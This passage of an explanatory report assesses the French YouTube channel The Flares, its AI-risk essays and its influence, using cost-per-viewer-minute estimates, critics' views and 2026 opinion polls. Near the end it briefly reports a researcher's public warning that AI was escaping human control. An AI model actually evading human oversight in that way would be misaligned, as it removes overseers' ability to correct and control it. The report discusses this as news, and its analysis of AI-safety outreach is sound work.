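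Leroux and Larivée, in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, compare believers in the singularity to pseudoscientists who use scientific language to make their claims look true. The comparison is unfair to work such as METR's, which makes forecasts that can be checked against later models, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who presents METR's chart of capabilities as evidence of extinction. The sociologist Dominique Boullier also objects, in *Bannir les IA voyous*, that general talk about "AI" ignores particular systems and companies, which leaves room for philosophy and even prophecy. This criticism applies much more to Omni, an invented machine with no identifiable maker, than to the METR video, which is about the measured performance of real models.

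### The case for speed

JulienG makes part of the accelerationists' case, although he is not one himself. He thinks AI will spread reasoning and "intellectual wealth" around the world, and calls its potential "globalement émancipateur" (broadly emancipating) for all of humanity. If so, every year of delay does harm, much of it to people with the least access to expertise.

Laurent Alexandre, who co-wrote *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (AI, the last-chance presidential election), is more urgent. In an interview about the book, he says AI should surpass nearly all humans in intelligence in 2027. "Nous sommes dans le déni" (we are in denial), he says, and "nous n'avons plus le temps de retarder notre adaptation" (we no longer have time to delay our adaptation). He wants universities to prepare students to work with AI, and he wants every senior civil servant who does not understand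 it dismissed.

Yet Alexandre is only partly an accelerationist. He wants France to adopt AI much faster, but would not let AI improve itself without human control or make decisions without human permission. He believes it could govern better than politicians, but calls handing it power "extrêmement dangereux" (extremely dangerous). Unlike LeCun, he expects superintelligence soon, during the next French president's term. On that question he is closer to Selle than to most sceptics, so the two had more in common when he appeared on The Flares in 2025 than his reputation might suggest.

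Alexandre and Pause IA differ mainly over whether anyone can change the pace of AI development. If the United States and China will race whatever France does, a French pause would harm France a great deal and make nobody much safer. This is a good argument against France slowing down alone, but Pause IA wants an international treaty, so his case for speed depends partly on how likely such a treaty is.

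Noyon finds the prospect comical. He describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, after the American president has an epiphany. First they disclose their computing power to each other. The group thinks this would be fairly easy because few companies supply the chips, as Pause IA also argues, and data centres are visible from space. Then the two countries stop training new models for a time and accept random inspections. In the next step, which Noyon finds the funniest, each country builds its new data centres within range of the other's missiles, so that either could destroy the other's computing power.

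## What is known about the channel's influence

Selle wants his videos to turn worry about AI into pressure on French politicians. For that to happen, people have to come across a video, understand it, change their minds and then act, and some drop out at every step. View counts measure the first step fairly well, but there is almost no public evidence on the other three for The Flares.

### From a view to a letter

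The channel has 8 million views, so many French speakers have at least started one of its videos. Selle reports "strong engagement" with his recent work on AI safety, but he gives no figures for comments, likes or minutes watched.

Nobody seems to have tested what viewers understand. The best-documented viewer is JulienG, the LinuxFr critic, who engaged closely with the Omni story and remained unconvinced. People who write long rebuttals are unusual, and quieter viewers may have reacted differently.

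A survey could show whether the videos change minds only if viewers answered the same question before and after watching. Many people who click on a video about extinction are probably already worried, so their worry afterwards would not show that the video had changed their minds.

Selle doesn't say how many viewers use the Pause IA tools he recommends, and Pause IA does not seem to have published a count of visitors or messages that came from The Flares. If Selle put a separate link under each video, Pause IA could count the people who arrived through it and the messages they sent.

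Even a fully persuaded viewer may do nothing. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an American poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers one explanation, that people tend to avoid reminders of their own death, and argues that talking directly about extinction may therefore be a poor way to mobilise the public. If so, Selle's essays could explain the risk well and still prompt few viewers to write letters.

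### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Donors can at least compare how much attention different channels get per dollar. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch proposed a way to do this in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, with an introduction by his collaborator Austin Chen. Neither is neutral, since Abramovitch distributes money through Manifund, which Chen helps to run, and Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship that Selle attended.

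The method estimates how many minutes people spent watching and then adjusts for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

Dividing the result by the cost of the videos gives a figure per dollar. *Qa* is the importance of the audience, which is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. *Qf* is how well the message gets across, with the average Rob Miles video set at 1. *Qm* is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. Where creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video on average. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the creator could otherwise earn.

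Abramovitch's article doesn't mention The Flares, and the channels whose data it describes all publish in English. The unweighted part of the formula is easy to apply to the METR video, though. With 104,000 views and a 33% watch share, each minute of the video's length is worth about 34,000 viewer-minutes. The rest depends on four assumptions:

- The video lasts 20 minutes.
- Selle's time and production costs come to the $60,000 a year he requested.
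- That sum pays for 24 essays, the minimum he promised.
- The podcasts cost nothing.

On these assumptions, the video cost $2,500 and produced about 690,000 viewer-minutes, or roughly 275 per dollar. This figure depends heavily on the video's length: a 10-minute video would produce about 137 per dollar and a 30-minute one about 412.

All of these are good results. When Mox, an organisation that helped to launch the Frame Fellowship, was recruiting creators, it estimated that AI safety videos yield about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimates that a dollar spent on promoting existing YouTube videos buys only about 8 viewer-minutes. But the METR video is the biggest recent success Selle reports, so it is weak evidence of his average. His 20-minute essays would each need about 45,000 views to reach 120 viewer-minutes per dollar over a whole year. He gave a view count for only one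 of the five essays he made in early 2026, and it's unclear whether the others came close to 45,000.

Abramovitch's main finding, that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, is not comparable with these figures because it includes the weights. For example, he estimated that Miles's channel had cost $1 million and produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar, but he gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which alone raises the figure to about 380. The Flares' score would depend just as much on who chose the weights. A donor who wants a pause would give its appeals for Pause IA a high *Qm*, while a committed accelerationist would give them a negative one.

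### What watch time misses

Michaël Trazzi makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, and appears to have been a Frame fellow in the same round as Selle. He disputed several of the numbers in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the article. He wrote that Abramovitch had got the watch time of Trazzi's TikTok clips wrong by a factor of ten. He also wanted to count only the four weeks he had worked under a grant. With both changes, his score rose from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

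Abramovitch accepted that his data might contain errors, but he rejected the lower cost figure. He argued that creators who work unpaid at first will eventually want a salary, so leaving out their time makes their work look cheaper than it is. The Flares, for example, ran for years on its founders' unpaid work, and its apparent cost per view would rise sharply if Selle were paid properly.

Abramovitch and Trazzi also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, and Trazzi gave it 2.7. Since two informed people differed by a factor of 13 over one channel, a funder cannot use the adjusted scores to decide which of two reasonably good channels deserves a grant.

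Trazzi's other correction applies to podcasts, which were half of what Selle made in early 2026. Trazzi said viewers watched on average only 12% of his most popular podcasts, well below the 33% Abramovitch assumed. But Flares episodes are long, and at 12% the average viewer would watch nearly ten minutes of an 80-minute episode, compared with under seven minutes of a 20-minute essay at 33%. Podcasts could therefore still do well on this measure if enough people start them.

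Trazzi's deeper objection is that donors should count the actions a video leads to, because action is what they want. He cites a May 2025 video by the channel Siliconversations, entirely about emailing politicians. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A video by the animation channel Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, got 1.4 million views but, as he understands it, led to far fewer emails.

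Selle's METR video would have produced about 2,600 messages at the Siliconversations rate and fewer than 150 at the Rational Animations rate. The lower figure is more realistic because the video was about a chart, not writing to politicians. Both rates come from English-language campaigns, however, and French viewers may respond differently.

Counting emails favours videos that ask viewers to do something quick. Trazzi acknowledges this and notes that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

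Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, points out that YouTube's watch time doesn't show whether viewers learned anything. He asks participants in his own AI workshop, at the start and end, how important the technology is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans, rather than to the internet or the Industrial Revolution, rises from about 10% to about 40%. Percy has an interest in promoting this format, and participants may give the answer they think he wants. Even so, The Flares lacks this kind of before-and-after evidence. Selle could cheaply collect a rough version by asking volunteers a few questions about instrumental convergence before and after an essay.

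### One popular video or many specialised ones

The EGO video that CeSIA advised on drew about 38 times as many views as the METR video, so a popular channel is the better way to tell as many French people as possible about AI risk once.

Some testimony suggests that EGO's viewers also remembered it. Commenting on CeSIA's funding request, Clément Dumas wrote that the video had made AI safety "much more mainstream in France". He said that many of his relatives had asked him about it, and that many students at a talk he gave on AI safety at his university had watched it and already knew the basics of alignment. Another commenter, Carolina Oliveira, noted that the video had over 300,000 likes, or 7.6% of its views, more than twice the usual rate she gives for the popular American YouTuber MrBeast.

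This evidence is weak because students who go to a talk on AI safety are more likely than others to have watched a video about it, and because both comments supported a request for money. But Dumas describes people asking questions and using what they had learned, and no comparable account of The Flares seems to exist.

A specialised channel can still return to a difficult subject many times, and Trazzi thinks people need this repetition to fully understand arguments about AI safety. He came to understand one well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, through an interview, then the text, then two videos, each of which added something. But he also suspects that viewers of AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so much of the repetition may reach people who are already committed. This is probably less of a problem in French, where viewers have fewer such channels to choose from.

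The best evidence that a specialised channel can matter comes from Rob Miles. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi replied that Miles is well known mainly because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. Being early could help Selle in the same way, since few established French channels focus on superintelligence. One or two people starting careers in AI safety because of The Flares could matter more than many thousands of views, but nobody seems to have said publicly that the channel led them to do so.

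### The September 2026 poll

French opinion about AI is close to what Selle might hope for. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the London pollster Public First surveyed 2,094 French adults online for the news outlet Politico. Levy (2026) reports in *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* that 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 26.6% called the risk moderate, 23.5% called it significant and 12.2% thought destruction almost certain. Only 6.3% saw no danger. Pausing development of the most advanced models was favoured by 48.3%, and 33.4% wanted to continue for the benefits.

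One respondent may use "moderate" to mean a 2% chance and another to mean 30%. People who fear extinction from AI may also have positive views of some of its uses. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, based on a survey of nine countries including France, reports that people are most positive about AI's effect on healthcare and everyday tasks, and typically most negative about its effect on jobs, news media and older people. So some of those who fear advanced AI may still welcome it in medicine.

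The Flares' audience is too small to explain the 62.3%. France has roughly 54 million adults. If all of the channel's nearly 80,000 subscribers lived there and had changed their minds because of Selle, the national figure would have risen by about 0.15 percentage points. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about two points, so the poll could not detect the channel's effect even in this implausible case.

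The American results suggest the same thing. Public First asked 2,064 adults in the United States the same question on the same days, and the answers expressing worry add up to 63%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Very few Americans can have watched a French-language channel, yet they were just as worried.

The news is a much more likely influence. On 8 September, five days before the poll began, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI was escaping human control. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on America's leading AI companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. These warnings probably frightened the public more that week than any YouTube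 essay could have, because they came from people building the technology.

The worry predated the news, so the news was not its whole cause either. In May 2026, CeSIA's poll found widespread fear of losing control of AI, and in June, Boursorama reported in *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois mais reste une "menace"* (2026) that most French people saw AI as a threat. These surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show how much opinion changed in September. Measuring what The Flares added would require comparing its viewers with similar people who had never watched it.
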